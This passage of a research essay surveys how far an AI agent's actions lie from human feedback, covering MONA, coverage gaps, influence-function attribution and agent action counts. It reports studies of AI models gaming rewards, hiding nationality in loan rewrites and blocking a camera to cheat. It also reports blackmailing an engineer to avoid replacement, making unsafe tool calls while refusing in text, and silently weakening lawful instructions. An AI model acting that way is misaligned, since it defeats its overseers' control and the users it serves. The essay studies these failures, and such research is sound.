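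Ordinary RL trains an agent to choose actions that maximise the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA trains it to maximise only the immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance. It gains nothing from a first step that is useful only for exploiting a flaw in the reward at the second step.

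In the first test, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the test cases depended on whether they were correct, not whether they were thorough. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by tests it never saw.

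In the second test, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten version alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary RL, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrite. In one example, it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

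The third was Camera Dropbox, a small grid game. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees this happen. But the agent can first block the camera with one box, then push both boxes in and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that agents trained with ordinary RL cheated in 91.5% of games, while those trained with MONA never did. Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the training looked, and cheating became more likely as that number grew.

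These experiments are some of the best evidence for the idea that distance matters, because in the two language tasks the agents received the same rewards and only their reach differed. But they are very small, with only two steps in each language task. The main grid result also relied on an approval score calculated from a policy already known to behave well. When Heath replaced that score with a learned one in short pilot runs, the best agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

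A short reach doesn't help if the approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task, the hidden signalling returned. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that just returns the expected answers. It also rules out effective strategies that the overseer wouldn't understand in advance, which is partly why Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems. Reach is separate from lag, since a person might rate a single step weeks after it happened.

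### Coverage and the missing tools

A model can have a short path, a modest KL and carefully limited rewards and still encounter situations unlike any in its training. Anthropic saw this with Claude 4. In a fictional test, Claude 4 models acting as a company's email agent learned that an engineer planned to replace them and was having an affair, and they sometimes blackmailed him.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for such behaviour: the safety training accidentally rewarded it, it came from other parts of training, or the safety training had a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, with no agents using tools. They suggest that in the blackmail test the model fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including stories about rogue AIs.

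Other groups have found the same gap between chat and tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matching requests with and without tools, in areas such as finance and healthcare. It measured how often a model that refused a harmful request in chat made an unsafe tool call on the matching request. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, then made unsafe calls on about 150 of those, or 52%. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, 10%, but it rarely called tools, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. The prompts with tools also named the tools to use, so differences in wording may explain part of the gap.

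A model can refuse a harmful request in writing while making the tool call that carries it out. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found a written refusal alongside 33.6% of the harmful tool calls that models made.

Training examples may never cover agents' work as thoroughly as they cover chat. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that examples can roughly cover single replies, but that an agent's possible courses of action multiply with every step. An agent that chooses among 20 tool calls at each of 60 steps has about 10^78 possible sequences. Nearly everything an agent does will therefore differ in some way from what people rated, so a useful coverage measure has to identify which differences matter.

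### When nearer training data didn't help much

The obvious way to fix a gap in coverage is to train on data that resembles the missing situations. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with scenarios closely modelled on their tests, which cover blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They kept only transcripts in which the model behaved well. They then tried much less similar data, using chats in which the user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice without using tools.

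| Extra training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, good behaviour with better explained reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

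(A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

Training on the advice chats matched training on the best near-copies with about 1/28 of the data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader, older set of alignment tests. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose production training included near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

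This is some evidence against the idea that nearer feedback is better, but it doesn't refute it. The 15% and 3% rows use the same kind of situation but different responses, so coverage can't explain the difference between them. For the better version, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about values such as honesty while it wrote the responses, then removed those instructions before training.

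The advice chats took even more work to produce. Claude drafted a prompt and revised it, wrote a response, then rewrote that response using the relevant section of Claude's constitution (Anthropic's document about how Claude should behave). Without the final rewrite, misalignment was 19%, slightly worse than with the plain near-copies, so dissimilar data wasn't better by itself. A fair test of similarity would rewrite both kinds of data in the same way and use the same number of tokens of each.

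The rewrite also shows how an extra step can reduce loss. It let the constitution shape the training text directly, much as forwarding the manager's original message would have given the database agent her rule directly.

Another experiment suggests that superficial similarity matters a little. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary safety chats and added descriptions of tools the model had no reason to use, along with more varied background instructions. Performance on the tests then improved faster during training. The effect was small but significant, though they made both changes together, so the tools may not account for all of it.

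### Why the same examples can teach different lessons

The same examples of good behaviour can teach models different things. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of a model on identical chats expressing preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After the chats, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. Any coverage measure based on the chats alone would give both copies the same value.

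The same method worked on a more serious problem. Li and colleagues trained models on documents explaining how an AI should think about being replaced, then on single-turn chats. Misaligned behaviour in agent tests fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another, although the chats contained no agent work. Neither the documents nor the chats alone produced nearly as large a drop.

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. OpenAI trained a model on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, then gave it ordinary reasoning training. The documents improved its answers to multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, but on agent tests it scored about the same as a model trained without the documents. We would expect this if coverage mattered a great deal.

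The two results may be compatible. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so its model read documents about good behaviour but didn't then practise it in chats. Li and colleagues found that the benefit came from combining the two. The combination may also be fragile, since *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that small amounts of conflicting data later in training can override what such documents teach.

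### Calculating coverage

Nobody has a standard formula for coverage, but its ingredients exist. One approach uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and gives 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A simple suggestion is to embed the situation of an action, embed every situation in which people gave feedback, and take the closest match:

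coverage(a) = the highest cosine similarity between a and any feedback situation

Taking the closest match avoids a problem with averages. If half the feedback was about poetry and half was about tax law, the average would lie between them, where there was no feedback.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives some evidence that this kind of measurement is useful. It calculates how well a set of human comparisons connects, in embedding space, to the cases in a test. Two well-known safety and helpfulness datasets connected poorly to the test. Reward models trained on them separated good replies from bad ones by a reasonable margin, but did worse than a reward model trained on better-connected data.

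*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) gives a reason not to rely too heavily on similarity. It measured how far a policy's replies were from the average of the reward model's training data. The most cautiously trained policies produced the closest replies, but the reward models' scores for those replies were less certain, apparently because the replies had become so similar to one another.

Embeddings could also miss the feature that mattered most for Claude 4, because a chat about blackmail shares much of its vocabulary with a task in which an agent could commit it. It therefore makes sense to report a short checklist beside the similarity score, covering whether the model had tools, whether a person was present, how many steps came before, and whether the model was advising or acting. Researchers could test the checklist with matched requests like those of Gupta and colleagues, changing one feature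 while keeping the rest as similar as possible and measuring how often the behaviour changes. They could then drop any feature that makes no difference.

The list should also include whether anyone is watching, but training can't cover that. *Norms at a Price* points out that a model that follows rules only when observed behaves, under observation, exactly like one that always follows them.

Model-written data complicates the calculation, because nobody judged the individual advice chats that worked so well for Kutasov and colleagues. The human input was mainly the constitution. It is better to calculate similarity to the situations people judged and similarity to the training examples separately, because a model can score high on similarity to the training examples and very low on similarity to the situations people judged.

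Outsiders can rarely calculate either. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) estimated how a new model would behave by running it on past user conversations, and the accuracy of the forecasts depended on how closely those conversations resembled later use. WildChat, a public collection of chats, was informative but predicted misbehaviour much less well than the developer's private records.

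## Estimating how much a piece of feedback changed a trained model

Suppose that when the model that later deleted 1,200 customer records was being trained, one rater preferred a reply that respected a user's prohibition over one that ignored it. To find how much that rating influenced the deletion, researchers would have to estimate how likely the deletion would have been without the rating, or if the rater had picked the other reply. They call this training data attribution. Changing an instruction to a running agent is much easier because it requires no training.

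### Training again without the label

The direct method is to train the model with and without the label and compare the results. If D is the training data, z is the label and m is a measurement of the trained model, such as the probability of a delete command in a given situation, then

influence of z = m(model trained on D) − m(model trained on D without z)

Doing this for every label is called leave-one-out retraining, and it needs a full training run per label. For 15,000 comparisons, a small set by industry standards, runs of one hour each would take about 20 months on one processor.

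Noise is an even bigger problem. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data give different models. Suppose the rate of unauthorised deletions varies between runs with a standard deviation of three percentage points. Comparing 12 runs that include a large block of labels with 12 that omit it gives a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is small enough to detect the effect of removing the block. But if a single label changes the rate by 0.01 points, estimating that change with a standard error half its size would take about 720,000 runs on each side.

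*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models and defines influence as a change in that distribution. In one small example, removing a single data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. That extra variation could matter a lot for an agent that should almost never delete anything.

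*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so that only the data differ between runs. It therefore estimates how the data affected one particular model, rather than how such data usually affect models. This is the right estimate for investigating the customer-records case, since only one model deleted the records.

### The influence function

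Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the answer without retraining. Instead of removing an example, imagine changing its weight very slightly. Let θ be the model's parameters and ℓ(z, θ) its loss on example z, meaning how badly it fits that example. With *n* examples and a little extra weight ε on z, training finds

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ ℓ(z_j, θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ)

At a minimum, the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each parameter) is zero. When ε changes, the minimum moves to wherever the gradient is zero again. Differentiating that condition at ε = 0 gives

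H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

and the chain rule converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the measurement:

dm/dε = −∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The training gradient, ∇ℓ(z, θ), describes how the example pulls on each parameter. The test gradient, ∇m(θ), describes how the measurement responds to each parameter. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how firmly the data as a whole hold the parameters in place. Its inverse makes an example's influence larger where the data hold the parameters loosely. Removing the example means setting ε to −1/n, so

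estimated change from removing z = (1/n) ∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

In a small example, 100 ratings, each 0 or 1, have a mean of 0.60. The model is a single number θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − x)² over the ratings x, so θ is the mean. For a rating of 1, the training gradient is 0.60 − 1 = −0.40. H is 1, and because the measurement is θ itself, the test gradient is also 1. The formula predicts that removing this rating lowers the mean by 0.40/100 = 0.0040. The actual new mean is 59/99, a drop of 0.00404.

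### Finding biased labels in a reward model

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to reward models in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. Each training example is a person's choice between two replies, and its loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the reward model gives to that choice. They measure the total loss on a validation set, a separate group of comparisons whose labels they trust. A training label counts as harmful if giving it more weight would raise that loss.

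Under this loss, reversing a label changes training more than removing it does. The label's training gradient is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it is very small when the model already predicts the label well. Reversing the label removes that gradient and adds an opposite one proportional to *p*, for a total change of 1 on the same scale. To a first approximation, reversing a label therefore has 1/(1 − *p*) times the effect of removing it, or twice the effect at *p* = 50% and 20 times at *p* = 95%.

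Min and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B through 42 million added parameters, so H would have nearly two quadrillion entries. They used DataInf, an existing approximation that replaces the inverse of H with an average of much simpler inverses. They also compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000 by shuffling the numbers, randomly flipping signs and summing the results in bins, which roughly preserves the products used in the formula. For 100,000 labels, this cut storage from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes and computing time from 28.8 hours to about 11.

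The test of the method used 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data, with some labels reversed. In one version, 6.56% of the labels were reversed to favour longer replies, and in another, 4.17% were reversed to favour more sycophantic ones. The validation set for length contained 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred reply was shorter, and the set for sycophancy contained 171 in which it was less sycophantic.

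Each detector's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random reversed label above a random untouched one. Influence functions scored 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for the other scoring methods. At the same false-alarm rate, they also detected more reversed labels than GPT-4o, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy.

The length test was fairly easy because every reversed label favoured the longer reply and every validation label favoured the shorter one. A survey using the original data, with no planted errors, is more convincing. Human annotators judged 47 of the 100 most harmful-looking labels to be wrong and 38 to be right, while they judged 13 of 100 random labels to be wrong. The scores are therefore better for choosing labels to recheck than for deleting labels automatically.

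Min and colleagues also simulated an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob, who weighed qualities such as correctness and verbosity differently. They computed influence scores from 432 of Alice's comparisons to identify which of Bob's 8,218 labels helped or hurt. A program then used the scores to adjust Bob's weights. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. Real labellers would be harder to correct, because Alice and Bob agreed completely on how correct or verbose each reply was, and the program used every score at once to adjust Bob's weights.

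None of these results establishes that an individual estimate is accurate. Checking that would require exact influence values, which Min and colleagues considered infeasible to compute for large language models.

### From the reward model to one action

These scores stop at the reward model, only one link from the rating. To reach the delete command, a calculation would have to multiply three things:

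effect on the action = (response of the action's log-probability to the policy's parameters) × (response of the policy's parameters to the reward model) × (response of the reward model to the label)

Influence functions estimate how the label changes the reward model. The effect of the policy's parameters on the action's log-probability is an ordinary gradient, which can be computed if a log preserves the agent's exact input. The effect of the reward model on the policy is much harder to calculate, because a different score changes how reinforcement learning updates the policy, which changes the replies the policy writes in the next round, and so on to the end of training.

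Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, made the first attempt at attribution for PPO, a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. They avoided the loop by examining one round at a time. One of their measurements is the log-probability of a chosen action in a chosen situation, which an investigation of the deletion would need. The method also helped in training a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic. When they dropped the replies with negative scores, roughly half of the total, the model surpassed standard training in less than half as many rounds. But they acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning.

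Looking at one round can also give the wrong answer. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found experiences in a simulated moon-landing game that seemed harmful at first but helped later. Their method follows an experience's effect through later updates and through the new experience that the altered policy collects. They compared its estimates with real retraining over two rounds on two simulated robots and found rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.22, where 1 means the order is exactly right and around 0 is no better than guessing. A simpler method that ignores these later effects had correlations of 0.06 and 0.14. Including the newly collected experience made almost no difference, which is encouraging because that part is awkward to calculate, but two rounds gave it little time to matter.

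Both methods start from the policy's own attempts rather than from a person's rating. So does *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), which uses attribution to filter out dubious reasoning during PPO training of language models. Combining such a method with Min and colleagues' would cover the whole path from rating to trained policy, but the errors of both would affect the result.

The path is shorter when developers train a policy directly on preferences. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examined an open model, OLMo 2 7B, that had started to comply with some harmful requests after this kind of training if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on its new, compliant answers and its old refusals, then looked for training pairs in which the accepted and rejected replies differed in the same way.

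Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs out of 378,000 and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected replies in those pairs instead cut it by 78%. This is direct evidence about a post-trained model, but it concerns thousands of labels at once. Language models had also generated the data, so the human input came earlier in the process. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the full dataset, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model judge every pair.

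### How well the estimates match retraining

The derivation of the influence function assumes that training ends at a true minimum of the loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that neural networks usually violate this assumption. Their loss often has flat or downward-curving directions, so H may have no usable inverse, and developers rarely train until the parameters settle. The standard fixes make H invertible but shift the estimate away from what leave-one-out retraining would give. Mlodozeniec and colleagues partly defend influence functions by showing that, under certain assumptions, they approximate the result of tracing a long training run step by step, even when the loss has no single minimum.

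Tracing the actual training run tends to work better. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of removing one example from one update, then compared the estimates with real reruns. Earlier methods assumed plain gradient descent, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation for Llama 3.2-1B from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67, depending on the learning rate. The estimates were worse at higher learning rates. In smaller networks, they also got worse as more updates followed the example, which suggests that influence is hardest to estimate for feedback from early in a long run.

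*MAGIC* calculates the derivative exactly through the whole training run, and Ilyas and Engstrom found that its predictions almost perfectly matched the results of retraining. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), each derivative takes about as much compute as training the model, and each test behaviour needs its own, though a single derivative covers every training example at once. The method is therefore practical for investigating one serious incident but impractical for everything an agent does in a day. It also requires small changes in the data's weights to have smooth effects, and many standard training routines need adjusting to meet that condition.

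| Training | What the researchers removed | Source | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, instruction tuning | Random 1% of examples | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.97 |
| GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | One example from one update | Deng and colleagues | 0.73–0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | One example from one update | Deng and colleagues | 0.28–0.67 |
| Simulated robots, two rounds of reinforcement learning | Subsets of experience | Liu and colleagues | 0.19–0.22 |

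The tests differ too much for a strict ranking, but the weakest match comes from the kind of training most relevant to agents. A correlation also reflects only the order of the effects, not their size. To check its influence scores, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) trained 270 small language models with different groups of data removed, but it cautions that the scores may not predict how large the effect of retraining will be.

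### Labels that matter only together

Suppose 50 raters compare the same two replies and all prefer the one that respects a prohibition. A very simple reward model learns one number, the gap *g* between the two scores, by minimising

50 · log(1 + e^(−g)) + g²/2

where the last term discourages extreme scores. The best gap is about 2.82, which gives the raters' choice a probability of 94.4%. Without one of the 50 labels, the probability is 94.3%. Without any of them, it is 50%.

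Each label therefore has an influence of about 0.08 percentage points. The 50 influences add up to roughly 4 points, although together the labels are responsible for 44. Someone who looked only at individual influences would conclude that nobody's feedback had taught the model to respect prohibitions. Reversing one label is more informative because it has about 18 times the effect of removing it, lowering the probability to 92.9%.

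This is the redundancy problem, and it can also distort estimates in the other direction. For a model that has seen none of these labels, adding the first raises the probability from 50% to 60%. Multiplying that effect by 50 would give a rise of 500 percentage points, which is impossible. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes this version, in which two near-duplicates each look important but adding both does little more than adding one. It corrects for this by adding a term for each pair of examples that accounts for their overlap. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes the opposite case, in which a group's total effect is much larger than the sum of its members' effects.

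Adding up the estimated influences of single training examples can rank groups of examples well by their effect on a model. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that predicted and actual group effects correlated well across many real datasets, even where the predicted sizes were far off. The paper also proves that this correlation need not hold in general. To measure feedback distance, it makes more sense to estimate the combined influence of all the labels that teach one lesson than to report a separate figure for each label.

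### When removing the right examples changes little

Removing even a large group of training examples can have surprisingly little effect. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours that appeared afterwards, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples by several attribution methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For every behaviour except refusing harmful requests, this was generally no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples paired "valid" with words like "feelings", yet removing a well-chosen 10% didn't make the model use the phrase any less.

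Training on coding problems alone also produced all seven behaviours to some degree, except that refusals did not increase. Rosser and Lee's best guess is that earlier training had already given the model an assistant-like character with these habits, and that almost any fine-tuning brought it out. If so, the fine-tuning examples did have little influence, and the feedback that mattered came earlier. A near-zero influence estimate can therefore mean that someone measured from the wrong feedback event.

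Attribution works better for narrow lessons. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on bad career advice, and it then gave harmful answers to 45% of unrelated test questions. Removing a random fifth of the advice barely changed this rate. Removing the fifth scored as most influential lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth scored as least influential raised it to almost 55%, averaged over 12 training runs. Scores calculated from one model worked less well for choosing another model's data, so a label's influence depends partly on the model.

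Influence functions aren't always the best way to find such examples. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats, then used different methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove. The model's rate of misaligned answers fell from 18.7% to 12.2% with an influence-function method, barely better than the 13.9% from random removal. It fell to zero when a language model read and scored the examples.

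Rewriting influential training examples can change a model's behaviour more reliably than removing them. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the most influence on whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers to encourage or discourage declining moved the behaviour in the intended direction in all four models tested, and generally by much more than rewriting random examples did. Together with Goodfire's result from swapping labels, this is a good reason to measure influence by reversing feedback as well as removing it.

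### The choice of test behaviour

Every influence score is relative to a chosen measurement, and a slightly wrong choice can make the score unreliable. When Min and colleagues took their validation comparisons from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.620.

A good score may also reflect the wrong feature of a behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence scores picked out those sentences. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact. According to their review of earlier work, *Concept Influence* (2026) found that the standard measurement favours examples related to general features of a test question, and that measuring a concept inside the model finds the intended trait more directly.

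In the customer-records case, using the probability of the exact delete command might mostly find training examples about databases. It would be better to use the log-probability of deleting minus the log-probability of asking permission first. Sindlinger and colleagues use a similar contrast, subtracting an example's influence on a wrong sentence from its influence on a nearly identical right one.

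### What is practical now

Developers can already use influence scores to decide which human labels to recheck, and finding 47 errors in 100 labels is a reasonable use of an annotator's time. They can also use attribution to find a group of examples that may be responsible for a behaviour, as long as they confirm the result by retraining several times and comparing it with random removal. Methods that need less compute, such as probes or a language model that reads the data, are worth trying first. For a model trained on a fixed dataset, developers can trace one important output back to every example using about as much compute as another training run.

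Nobody can yet reliably calculate how much one person's rating changed one action of an agent trained with reinforcement learning. For the deletion, the developer could instead reverse all the comparisons that concern prohibitions, repeat the training several times, and measure how the odds of deleting rather than asking permission change in the recorded situation. Retraining a frontier model would be extremely expensive, so the developer would probably use a smaller one, and Paulo and colleagues' results suggest that the answer might not fully apply to the frontier model. Outsiders couldn't run even the smaller experiment without the training data.

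## Counting actions and hand-offs in a running agent

Anyone with a log of human messages, tool calls and hand-offs can measure how far a running agent has moved from human input by counting the entries, without retraining the model.

The most direct count is the number of actions since the chosen feedback event. If the agents had already taken *n_f* actions when event *f* occurred, then for action number *n* in the run

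actions since f = n − n_f

For the manager's approval in the customer-records case, that is 60 − 14 = 46. The hand-off count is the number of times the task passed from one agent to another on its way to the agent that acted.

Actions per prompt is a rougher count. It divides the number of actions in a session by the number of prompts a person sent, so it describes the session as a whole and doesn't show how far any one action is from the prompt before it. A session with ten prompts and 100 actions averages ten actions per prompt, even if 91 of those actions followed the last prompt.

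All three depend on how a system divides up its work. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that delegate, describes a literature review that a single agent finished in 51 steps. A version with subagents also succeeded but took 97 steps, mostly because it gave the final write-up to a specialist that used 70.

Actions also differ widely in importance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run contained 98 actions, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. It therefore makes sense to count actions with outside effects separately.

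The same example shows that a high count can result from failure instead of causing it. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that repeated failed attempts can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

### Counting the approvals an agent needs

Another approach is to count how often an agent needs a person. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose two such measures for agents that work under a security policy. The policy flags a tool call for approval when, for example, text from an untrusted email could have influenced it. If *v* is the number of flagged calls in a run, then

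human-in-the-loop load = the sum of v over all the tasks the agent completes

TCR@k = the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v no greater than k

If an agent attempts four tasks, completes three of them with 0, 1 and 4 flagged calls, and fails the fourth, its load is 5. Its task completion rate (TCR) is 25% at TCR@0, 50% at TCR@1, and 75% from TCR@4 upward.

The load should be reported with a completion rate. If this agent had also failed the task with four flagged calls, its load would have dropped from 5 to 1, which looks like an improvement. Nobody reviews anything in these tests, so both measures count the approvals an agent would need and assume that a person would grant them.

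Lowering the load can even increase the distance. In one of Kolluri and colleagues' examples, an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a flagged call. The user can approve the ten calls one at a time or endorse the email once. Endorsing the email cuts the load from ten to one, but the tenth call then comes ten actions after the user's decision instead of immediately after it. The added distance is probably fine if the user read the list.

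Developers have tended to keep these distances short. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and focused on 86 systems in production or pilot use. They found that 68% of deployed agents ran at most ten steps before a human intervened. The teams they interviewed had given up some capability to keep control.

The data was collected between April and November 2025, partly through the researchers' own professional networks, so it's a weak guide to agents at the end of 2026. It also can't show that short runs are safer, because teams limit the length of a run according to how much they trust the agent and how serious a mistake would be.

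### Longer chains and better results

A more recent and much larger study covers everyday coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four rounds of prompt and response. A prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100.

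Anthropic also had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude did most of the planning. The number of actions per prompt therefore seems to be a decent rough indicator of how much a person has handed over.

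Anthropic found that experts set off longer chains of actions than novices and succeeded more often, so greater distance from human input does not seem to make failure more likely in any simple way. A typical prompt from a novice set off about five actions, while one from an expert set off about 12. Novice sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. (Verified success means that a model judged the session successful and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests.) Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of expert sessions still reached verified success, compared with 4% of novice ones.

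This is probably because an expert's prompt determines more of what the agent does next. In one of Anthropic's examples, an accountant with no Python experience spells out the reconciliation rules that a script has to apply. The twelfth action after that prompt may be closer to what the user wants than the second action after "fix my spreadsheet". The feedback behind the expert's longer chains has better coverage and probably more influence, but an action count doesn't measure either.

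Two things weaken this result. Claude inferred each user's expertise from the transcript, partly from whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a smooth session might make its user look more expert. The difference in chain length also shrinks when Anthropic controls for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model family. Each step on its five-point expertise scale then adds about 9% more actions, or about 41% over four steps, compared with a 140% difference in the raw figures.

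The study also compares different people, so it doesn't show that an expert who normally gets 12 actions from a prompt would do equally well with 50. It leaves out non-interactive runs, where chains are probably longest.

Failure is common at very short distances too. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful work orders, such as drafting payment terms that the user had already negotiated, and measured how often a model weakened or changed the instructions without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 42.8% of the prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 for 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. Every model wrote its draft straight after the instruction, with no hand-offs, so distance can't account for the differences between them.

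### Delegating the same document again and again

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests what happens when someone keeps giving a model new work on a document without checking the results. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

Checking thousands of edits by hand would be slow, so the benchmark pairs every edit with one that reverses it. In one example, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. A fresh session then merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so a program can score the result by comparing the two. The comparison is specific to each field. For a recipe, it ignores a change from 200g of butter to 0.2kg but penalises a change to 800g. Ten of these round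 trips make 20 interactions.

After 20 interactions, the three best models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose documents scored 80.9% on average, Claude Opus 4.6 (73.1%) and GPT-5.4 (71.5%). These three lost an average of about 25% of the content, compared with about 50% across all 19 models.

Python code was the main exception. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved it almost perfectly, and Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports an average loss below 1% for Python workflows under strong models. Laban and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that models do best in structured fields where a program can verify the answer, a check developers can use as a reward in training. Python's better result looks like an effect of training coverage, since a Python file and a recipe went through the same number of interactions but ended up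 in very different condition.

These scores are probably too pessimistic for current models. The best models tested date from early 2026, and there don't seem to be published scores for their successors. Among OpenAI's models, the score rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. Microsoft Research also describes the benchmark as a stress test. The models had no tools in the main experiment, but four OpenAI models did somewhat worse when Laban and colleagues gave them a basic set.

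DELEGATE-52 shows a problem with counting from the latest instruction. Each of the 20 edits had its own explicit instruction, so that count stayed low throughout, while the number of edits since anyone had compared the document with the original kept growing. For this kind of work, it is better to count from the last time a person checked the result, and an instruction to make another edit shouldn't reset the count.

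The damage was also very uneven, with about 80% of the total loss coming from occasional round trips in which a document lost at least ten points. Some early scores were also misleading. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%.

### Do losses compound at every hand-off?

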